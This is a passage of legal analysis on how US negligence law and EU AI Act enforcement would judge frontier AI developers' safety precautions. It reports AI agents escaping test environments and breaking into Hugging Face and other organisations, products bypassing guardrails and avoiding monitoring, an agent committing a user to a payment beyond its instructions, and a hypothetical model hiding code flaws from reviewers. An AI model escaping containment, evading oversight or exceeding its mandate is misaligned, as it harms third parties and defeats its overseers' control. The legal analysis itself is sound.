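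Even a claimant who wins on the formula may lose on causation. Suppose the $50 million programme would have cut the risk from 0.15% to 0.09%. That reduction of 0.06 percentage points is enough to justify the cost, but it removes only two fifths of the risk. If a disaster happened without the programme, the programme probably wouldn't have prevented it. Claimants normally have to prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented their injury, so they would need evidence about how this particular disaster happened, such as a log of the model doing exactly what the missing test looked for.

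### What other companies do

Jurors who can't choose between experts will probably look at how the rest of the industry behaves. The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions for the Second Circuit. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The evening before, the government's weather station at Arlington had forecast stronger winds, in time for the tugs to take shelter. Neither tug received the forecast, because the only radios aboard belonged to the masters and weren't working.

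Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and the court had to decide whether the other lines could defend their lack of radios as common practice. Judge Learned Hand held that they could not. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must have the last word. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the crews could not have learned of the danger any other way.

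The holding is narrower than those famous remarks. Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't. He wrote that where some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". A developer whose rivals are divided over a precaution is in the same position. If one company ran automatic monitoring on its internal tests and three did not, the three could not claim that custom protects them.

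However, everyone in the tug case agreed that a working radio would have picked up the forecast. If one laboratory adopts a slow, expensive test that may not detect anything, the others have a decent argument that they were waiting for evidence that it works rather than lagging behind.

Complying with custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, but it "does not preclude a finding of negligence", according to section 13 of the Restatement, quoted in H2O's open casebook chapter *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. The defendant is entitled to present that evidence. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (Justia), a foul ball hit a player in an unprotected part of a dugout, and Iowa's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against the school partly because the trial judge had excluded the school's evidence of custom.

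In medical cases, courts show more deference and let professional custom set the standard, so a doctor who does what competent colleagues do has usually taken enough care. A court would have good reasons to refuse AI developers similar treatment, even if they argued that their work is technical too. Developers have no licensing body or long-settled professional practice, and many of the people at risk from a frontier model have never dealt with the company that made it.

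Hand also gave weight to the decision of four other tows to take shelter that afternoon after an earlier and milder forecast. He valued their decision as the opinion of impartial experts who had acted on it at the time. A rival's decision to postpone a release after a worrying test could carry the same weight in an AI case, since the rival gave up revenue and was not thinking about a lawsuit.

### Breaking or obeying a statute

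A claimant who shows that the developer broke a safety law may not need to prove carelessness separately. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation counts as negligence (known as negligence per se) if the statute was designed to protect against the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut (Justia, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*).

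Breaking a statute helps show negligence only if the statute addresses what caused the accident. In the tug case, federal law required certain ships to carry radio transmitters, but Hand thought this irrelevant because transmitters are for calling for help, and the tugs had needed to hear weather reports. Similarly, a developer that publishes a transparency report late has broken SB 53, but the delay will seldom have caused an injury.

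The case is harder when a developer violates its own framework. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that a second team will check each new model for help with chemical weapons. The company skips the check, and a criminal uses the model in an attack that kills 60 people. Failing to follow the framework violates SB 53, and mass death from a chemical weapon is the sort of catastrophe the act addresses. The victims' families could plausibly claim the presumption.

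The company would have two main replies. The first is that the company, not the legislature, created the rule requiring a second team. The second, if the framework is worded loosely, is that its promise is too general to support negligence per se. A New Mexico court held, in a decision on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, that a breach isn't negligence per se if the duty is stated only in abstract or general terms and a jury would have to judge reasonableness anyway. A promise of "appropriate review" would be too general, but a promise that a second team will check every model might be specific enough. This gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

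If the same attack killed five people, a court might hold that SB 53 was not designed to prevent it, because the toll would be far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars consider the law on statutes and negligence a muddle, and blames courts' focus on statutory purpose. The example suggests why that focus causes problems, since the same check was missing and each family's loss is just as great whether the attack kills five people or 60.

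Section 15 of the Restatement excuses a violation of a statute if, among other things, the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply or the statute's requirements were confusing. A developer that tried hard to follow its framework and failed could owe the state a fine under SB 53 without being found negligent.

Breaking a statute hurts a defendant's case more than obeying one helps it. Under section 16, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. In the Massachusetts case *Mannino v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, a jury found that a train's crew had given the signals the law required at a road crossing, but the court held that the railway still had to take other reasonable precautions.

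Some courts are more generous to defendants. Primerus, a society of law firms, cites federal decisions that ended cases before trial because the defendant had met an industry standard. Those standards covered particular products, whereas SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model must be. A developer that has obeyed it has therefore shown mainly that it published a plan and followed it.

### The weight of frameworks, guidance and the EU Code

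A claimant's lawyer would probably begin with the developer's own framework. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat every breach as negligence, partly to avoid penalising companies for promising more than the law requires. A framework is also good evidence of what the company foresaw. A developer that lists loss of control among its risks would struggle to convince a jury that no one in the industry had thought of it.

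Following its own framework helps a developer less, because the developer chose what the framework says. Rivals' frameworks are a better measure, and SB 1047 would have made comparison with them one of four factors for judging care. A jury can make the same comparison without a statute. The developer could fairly object that those frameworks describe plans, which its rivals may not follow under pressure to release.

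The main federal guidance is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards like this one already have legal force, because American courts measure negligence by reasonable practice and a published standard is evidence of what is reasonable. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face.

Under New Mexico's model jury instruction for product suppliers, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care but not conclusive. The Restatement's commentary likewise groups government recommendations and private standards with custom. But NIST's framework describes how to organise risk management without specifying how much testing is enough, so two companies could both claim to follow it even if one tested for a month and the other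 for an afternoon. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require companies to document how they trade off one risk against another and why, which would give a jury more concrete evidence to examine.

The EU Code of Practice is more specific, but it doesn't bind American courts, and breaching it would not be negligence per se in California. It matters in practice because developers often sell the same model in Europe and America. If a company has told the AI Office that independent experts tested its model for 20 business days, it can't easily persuade a California jury that such testing is impractical. A company that never signed could argue that the Code reflects European political choices, but it would still have to explain why a measure its competitors take was too burdensome for it.

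The most important evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care would probably be its rivals' actual conduct and its own records. A jury can understand both without first deciding whether a standards body was right.

### Foreseeability and other people's crimes

Foreseeability matters again once the judge has found a duty. When jurors decide whether the developer breached that duty, they consider what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Foreseeability also limits how far liability extends, because the harm must be of the general kind that made the conduct careless.

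The result can depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. Few people could have predicted that a particular model would break into a particular company by a particular route, but many predicted that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might get out of a test environment and damage somebody's computers. American courts usually require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, which favours claimants. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses the argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't tell a court how to divide the blame between a developer and a user.

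Other people's wrongdoing doesn't automatically end a defendant's responsibility. In the barge case, the tug's crew had failed to secure the lines, but Hand thought the barge's owner should have expected some careless work in such a busy harbour. It is harder to hold a defendant responsible for someone else's deliberate crime, but courts do so when the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, courts in Arizona and Indiana have held people who illegally sold guns to minors negligent per se.

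Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm done by third parties if its security was inadequate. The comparison suits theft of a model's weights better than misuse by a paying customer, because a reactor operator is supposed to keep strangers away from its fuel, while an AI company sells access to millions of people with legitimate purposes. The company can't examine each customer's motives, but it can block certain requests, and its own framework usually lists help with biological and chemical weapons as a danger to guard against. A developer that left out a cheap filter for those requests would struggle to blame the attacker alone.

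### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted by itself

A developer might prefer to blame the model, which has no legal personality and so can't be sued. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn that an AI system's independence can shield the people behind it by obscuring the foresight and intent on which legal responsibility usually depends.

California bars the simplest version of this defence. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which added the section, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

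The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger $812.02. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

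TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, worried that courts might read it as forbidding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators responded in September 2025 with amendments that preserve other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

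AB 316 is narrow. It stops a developer from arguing, "The model did this by itself, so we aren't responsible," but the developer may still argue, "No reasonable developer could have foreseen that the model would do this, so we weren't careless." The second argument relies on the same evidence about the model's surprising behaviour, but a developer who makes it invites the jury to examine its tests and warnings. A developer with a bad record of ignoring warnings will not want that. AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful.

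### The Hugging Face breach as a negligence claim

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cybersecurity skills. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

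California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI over the breach on grounds other than negligence. If Hugging Face sued for negligence to recover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, it might first have to overcome a rule that bars many negligence claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face would argue that the intrusion damaged its property, and OpenAI would argue that the cleanup costs were purely financial. Assume that the claim survives and a jury has to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

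Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had warning of the danger and already possessed a relevant precaution. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's report on OpenAI noted that this behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the guardrails the company uses on production models would have detected the incident as unsafe.

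In Hand's terms, the burden of applying an existing system to internal tests looks small. The probability of an escape was no longer remote once agents had begun to escape, and models trained to attack computers could do serious damage outside the test environment. OpenAI had already built the system and was using it elsewhere, whereas the tug owner in 1928 could have bought the device the tugs lacked but had not.

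OpenAI could answer that it was running the tests to make its models safer. Evaluators have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, and testers who follow the EU Code would also use a version with few safeguards. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models. A guardrail that detects cyberattacks might also be of little use during a cyberattack exercise, because it would keep flagging behaviour that the testers had requested. Staff may have seen hundreds of odd events that spring and learned which ones mattered only after the breach. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

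Hugging Face probably has the stronger argument on the published evidence. Reducing the safeguards inside a test is a reason to strengthen the ones around it, and an alarm could have detected traffic leaving the environment without being triggered by permitted attacks inside it. Delangue's remark helps OpenAI on the scale of the attack, but not much on whether some kind of escape was foreseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger case if the warnings turned out to be ambiguous, or if no one could have adapted the production guardrails in time.

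The public evidence has gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that published an outside analysis of the attack, examined only events from 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dispute over care would largely concern May and June, and a claimant could demand internal records from those months before trial.

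OpenAI has since announced tighter network controls, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. California's rules of evidence would stop Hugging Face from using these improvements to prove negligence, because allowing that could discourage companies from fixing problems. This rule wouldn't exclude evidence about the guardrails in production, since they existed before the breach.

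### Do similar failures at other laboratories excuse OpenAI?

Other laboratories have reported broadly similar test failures. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), Florida's Attorney General alleges that by late September OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI products bypassed guardrails, escaped isolated environments or tried to avoid monitoring. No court has tested that figure, which seems to combine trivial events with serious ones. OpenAI also pointed to the other laboratories when California sued it.

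Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following a common practice does not in itself excuse a developer. If every laboratory tested dangerous models behind the same weak barriers, a jury could find all of them careless. Failures at several companies are also different from a custom. They may show that containing these models is difficult even for competent engineers, which a jury should take into account, or they may equally show that the companies were all rushing.

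What OpenAI learned about its rivals in August does not show what it should have known in July. But every developer will have had notice before the next breach, so an escape that a jury might forgive in the summer of 2026 would be much harder to defend a year later, even if the whole industry were still using the same barriers.

### Standards that scholars have proposed

Some scholars want to replace the general reasonableness standard with a more definite list of required features for AI systems. Yao proposes a four-part "Reasonable Agent" standard under which, roughly, an agent should check its actions against the limits it has been given, disclose gaps in its information, confirm important steps with the user as it works, and keep a log that investigators can use.

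In one of Yao's cases, a man told an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer could have prevented this by making the agent get approval before committing the user to a large payment, and a court could see from the log where the agent exceeded its instructions.

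The standard is less helpful for the Hugging Face breach, where the developer's containment of the agents mattered more than whether they kept logs or asked for confirmation. No customer had given the agents instructions, and the victim had no relationship with them. A log would help to reconstruct events, but a user's confirmation protects outsiders only if the user is paying attention and wants to protect them.

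Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture (its built-in limits and monitoring) as a proxy for its makers' care, its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, and its capacity to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight. The proxy for care is sensible and close to what courts already do with machinery, where a missing guard is evidence of careless design. The proxy for foresight is riskier, because negligence law judges the developers, and a model may be able to predict a consequence that none of them thought of.

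Kierans and colleagues would extend the duty of care to a model's development, because a dangerous model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it. The July breach happened during internal testing, which makes this proposal the most timely of the three. It also requires the smallest change to the law, because Section 1714 already covers careless conduct of any kind, whether or not the defendant has released a product.

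### Lawsuits so far

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach have mostly avoided negligence claims. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law, neither of which requires proof of negligence. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Such knowledge would help LASST's claim under the computer crime statute, which mostly covers people who act knowingly.

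LASST was not itself hacked. It says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. It wants a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, went to court against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the same week. He asked for an order stopping the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. He called ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product", which is close to the unreasonable-risk wording that California's legislators dropped. California's nuisance and unfair competition suit followed in November, and by mid-month no court had ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct broke the law.

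Families have sued another developer for negligence over harm to children. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot, and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go forward in May 2025. *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a related case in Texas, included claims of negligence and strict liability. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits. Settlements set no precedent, so these cases produced no finding on what a careful developer would have done.

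Even a verdict would have been an uncertain guide to how courts would treat catastrophic risk. The companion-chatbot cases concern one person's long conversations with a product, which the company can usually retrieve. The danger to a distressed teenager is familiar, and a developer can use its own records to estimate how often it arises. Precautions such as age checks and referrals to a crisis line have a known cost. A jury could apply Hand's reasoning to these facts without choosing between experts whose estimates of the probability of harm differ by a factor of a thousand, as it might have to in a case about catastrophic risk.

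## How would the European Commission and EU courts judge a developer's measures?

In the EU, a regulator can examine a developer's precautions before anyone is harmed, whereas an American jury would consider them only after someone had suffered harm and sued. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. The EU's courts become involved if a provider challenges one of the Commission's decisions.

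### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's online text of the AI Act contains the main powers in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101.

| Step | Condition | What the provider may face |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Handing over safety documents and answering questions |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Giving access to the model, including source code |
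| Demand for mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Adding safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Losing some or all of the EU market |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider infringed its duties intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

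If a provider's model gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's servers, the AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" or go straight to a written request. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. The provider would have to hand over its evaluations of the model and answer further questions, such as who was monitoring the test. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is misleading.

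If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.

An evaluation can be intrusive. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, because a provider that could see the Commission's tests might train its next model to pass them.

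The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When choosing them, it must take into account any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. This could limit its choice, since few organisations know how to test frontier models and many of those work for developers.

With this access, the AI Office can check a provider's claim that its tests were state of the art by running a newer test to see whether the provider missed something.

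Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can demand better safeguards only after an evaluation raises serious concern. It can't use Article 93 just to make a provider rewrite a poor safety framework, although it could fine the provider for infringing Article 55. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case.

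In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the Act. This power comes from the implementing regulation, and none of the four articles mentions it, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the infringement to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

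### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named its recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

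On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

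In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about its Claude model, which had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left the model with real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

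In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any finding of infringement or any fine.

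### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Both companies could object that the escapes happened during testing. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The text of the rules offers little support for that reading. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, and letting a model attack a server in Paris doesn't count as supplying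 it.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything a provider does with a model after its main training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle. So if the agents ran on a variant of a model already on sale in the EU, its provider already owed these duties. The Act would be much harder to apply to a wholly new model that the provider had never released. The Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

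Even if the Act did not cover the escaped model, the escape could be evidence about models that the Act does cover. A provider that used the same methods to assess its released models would have to explain why those assessments were more reliable.

### What negligence means in Article 101

The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market without showing that the provider was at fault. A provider that had taken every precaution known to the industry might still have to withdraw its model if the remaining danger were serious enough. However, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

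EU competition law has long used the same words. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that a company acts at least negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive. A lawyer's mistaken advice that the conduct was legal does not excuse the company. The Court applied much the same test to GDPR fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023).

Unlike the Hand formula, the European test depends on whether the company could have failed to realise that it was infringing the law. But when the law requires a provider to use state-of-the-art tests, the Commission can't decide this without considering what a competent provider would have known about testing, which brings a standard of care into EU law.

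Suppose researchers publish a better test for sabotage in March, and two of a provider's rivals adopt it in May. In September the provider, whose own scientists have cited the paper, releases a model after using only the old test. The provider could hardly claim it didn't know its methods were out of date. If the paper had appeared a week before the release, the provider might still have infringed Article 55, but it would have a good argument that it was not negligent.

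A provider might also argue that the standard was too unclear. The novelty of a legal issue doesn't rule out a finding of infringement, but it can affect the penalty. In 2014 the Commission found that Motorola had abused its market power in enforcing a patent, but imposed no fine, partly because no EU court had ruled on the issue. The first provider to misjudge what "state of the art" requires could hope for similar treatment, but later ones could not.

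The possible fines are far higher than those in the American state laws. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, comply with such a standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the provision.

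**The Code of Practice.** Following the Code helps a provider show compliance, but the Code's statement of objectives states that this is not conclusive evidence. The AI Office could find that a signatory had completed every step but still failed to mitigate a systemic risk, for instance because its criteria for acceptable risk were too lax.

Signing still has advantages. The provider knows which documents the AI Office will expect, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though it doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. Presumably signing would reduce the fine for a company that kept its commitments, but not for one that ignored them.

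The Code's legal status has become slightly unclear. Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* shows that the original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That power no longer appears in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It found the present Code adequate in August 2025 and would probably treat that as approval, but the amended article doesn't make this explicit.

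**Harmonised standards** are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with that standard has a presumption of conformity, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. The Commission would then have to show that the provider had still breached its duties. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on cyberattack tests would not help a provider defend its safeguards against biological weapons.

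No harmonised standard for the Article 55 duties appears to exist yet. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service, describes work on standards for high-risk AI systems. The Commission could also adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption under the European Commission's *Article 41*. Either would give providers more certainty than the Code does, if its drafters could agree on what to require.

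**Alternative adequate means.** A provider that uses neither has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. The AI Office would probably compare them with the Code, since that is the most detailed account of compliance available. For example, a provider that tested a model for three days would need a good reason for not taking the Code's 20 business days.

Arab48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the duties in Article 55 still apply to it if its models present systemic risk.

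### How EU courts treat scientific disagreement

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. No EU court appears to have reviewed a decision about a frontier model under the AI Act. The best guide is therefore how judges have treated scientific disputes in other fields, where the leading case concerns animal feed.

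In December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Ministers feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. An EU scientific committee had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only company that made it, sued and lost (*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, T-13/99, 2002).

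The court, now called the General Court, held that public authorities may act before science has fully established that a risk is real or how large it is, but not on mere conjecture. They need a risk assessment that draws on independent experts and the best data available at the time. An authority that departs from its own experts' conclusion must give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, not which scientists were right.

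The court also said that scientists estimate a risk and a public authority decides how much risk society should accept. Under the Code, a provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But if the Commission orders a withdrawal, judges would probably let the Commission apply its own view of what is acceptable.

Suppose the AI Office's experts get a model to hide flaws in code from reviewers in 18% of attempts, while the provider's experts, using a different method, measure 4%. The Commission orders the provider to restrict the model. If the provider challenged the order, judges would check whether the Commission's experts had tested the model properly, considered the provider's results and explained the difference, rather than decide which figure was right. If the experts had done so, the Commission would probably win, even if many specialists preferred the lower figure.

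This review is substantive. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case that the Commission lost, the Court of Justice required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it can support the conclusion. A vague worry that a model might one day deceive its users would fail that test, and would hardly amount to the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires before the Commission can demand mitigation.

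Scientific uncertainty therefore favours the Commission when it orders a precaution, whereas in an American negligence case it tends to favour the developer, because the claimant has to prove carelessness. Slow litigation also helps the Commission. Pfizer waited almost four years for its judgment, and the court refused to suspend the ban in the meantime. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so the decision whether to suspend an order withdrawing it could matter more than the final ruling. An applicant for suspension must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage, and judges seldom accept lost revenue as irreparable.

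### Why a fine gets closer scrutiny

The courts have more power over fines. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", which means they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of the right amount, so a provider that appeals risks paying more.

That power concerns the penalty. The court reviews separately whether the provider infringed the Act. In competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the presumption of innocence gives the company the benefit of any doubt. If judges treat AI Act fines the same way, the conflicting figures of 18% and 4% might justify restricting the model but not fining the provider for releasing it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined the provider for something easier to prove, such as using an obsolete test or giving a misleading answer to a request for information.

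### Claims by injured people

The AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Businesses that build on a model may complain to the AI Office about its provider, as Mondaq notes, but they won't receive damages by doing so. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. Negligence claims therefore depend on each country's law.

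Product liability law is more uniform. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A breach of the AI Act could help a claimant show that a product was defective, because national courts must presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. It is unsettled whether the duties in Article 55 are such requirements. If they are, a Commission decision against a provider would be valuable evidence in later claims.

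The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market, which protects a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test.

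### The defence that nobody could have known

The directive keeps the 1985 directive's defence for defects that no one could have discovered given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". Member states may remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, so a developer could be liable in one country and not in another.

The leading case on its meaning is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). The test in British law was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this wording replaced strict liability with negligence, because judges would look at what a reasonable manufacturer does.

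The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts were applying the law wrongly. But the Court interpreted the defence strictly. The standard is the most advanced knowledge at the time, regardless of the industry's usual safety practices. The manufacturer's own knowledge is also irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed. The only limit is that the advanced knowledge must have been accessible.

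To explain accessibility, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find it. AI developers will seldom have that excuse, because safety researchers tend to post their papers online in English, often before peer review. A warning in one such paper could defeat the defence even if no company had acted on it. The defence would probably survive if the risk was known only through a rival's unpublished discovery.

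This is stricter than American negligence law, where industry custom counts as evidence of care. Under the European defence, it does not matter that no company used a test if published research would have revealed the defect.

The 1985 directive judged knowledge as of the day the product went into circulation. The new directive also covers the period during which the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates. A company that runs its model on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new research for as long as it offers the model. A company that has published the weights and stopped supplying updates may be able to rely on what people knew when it released the weights.

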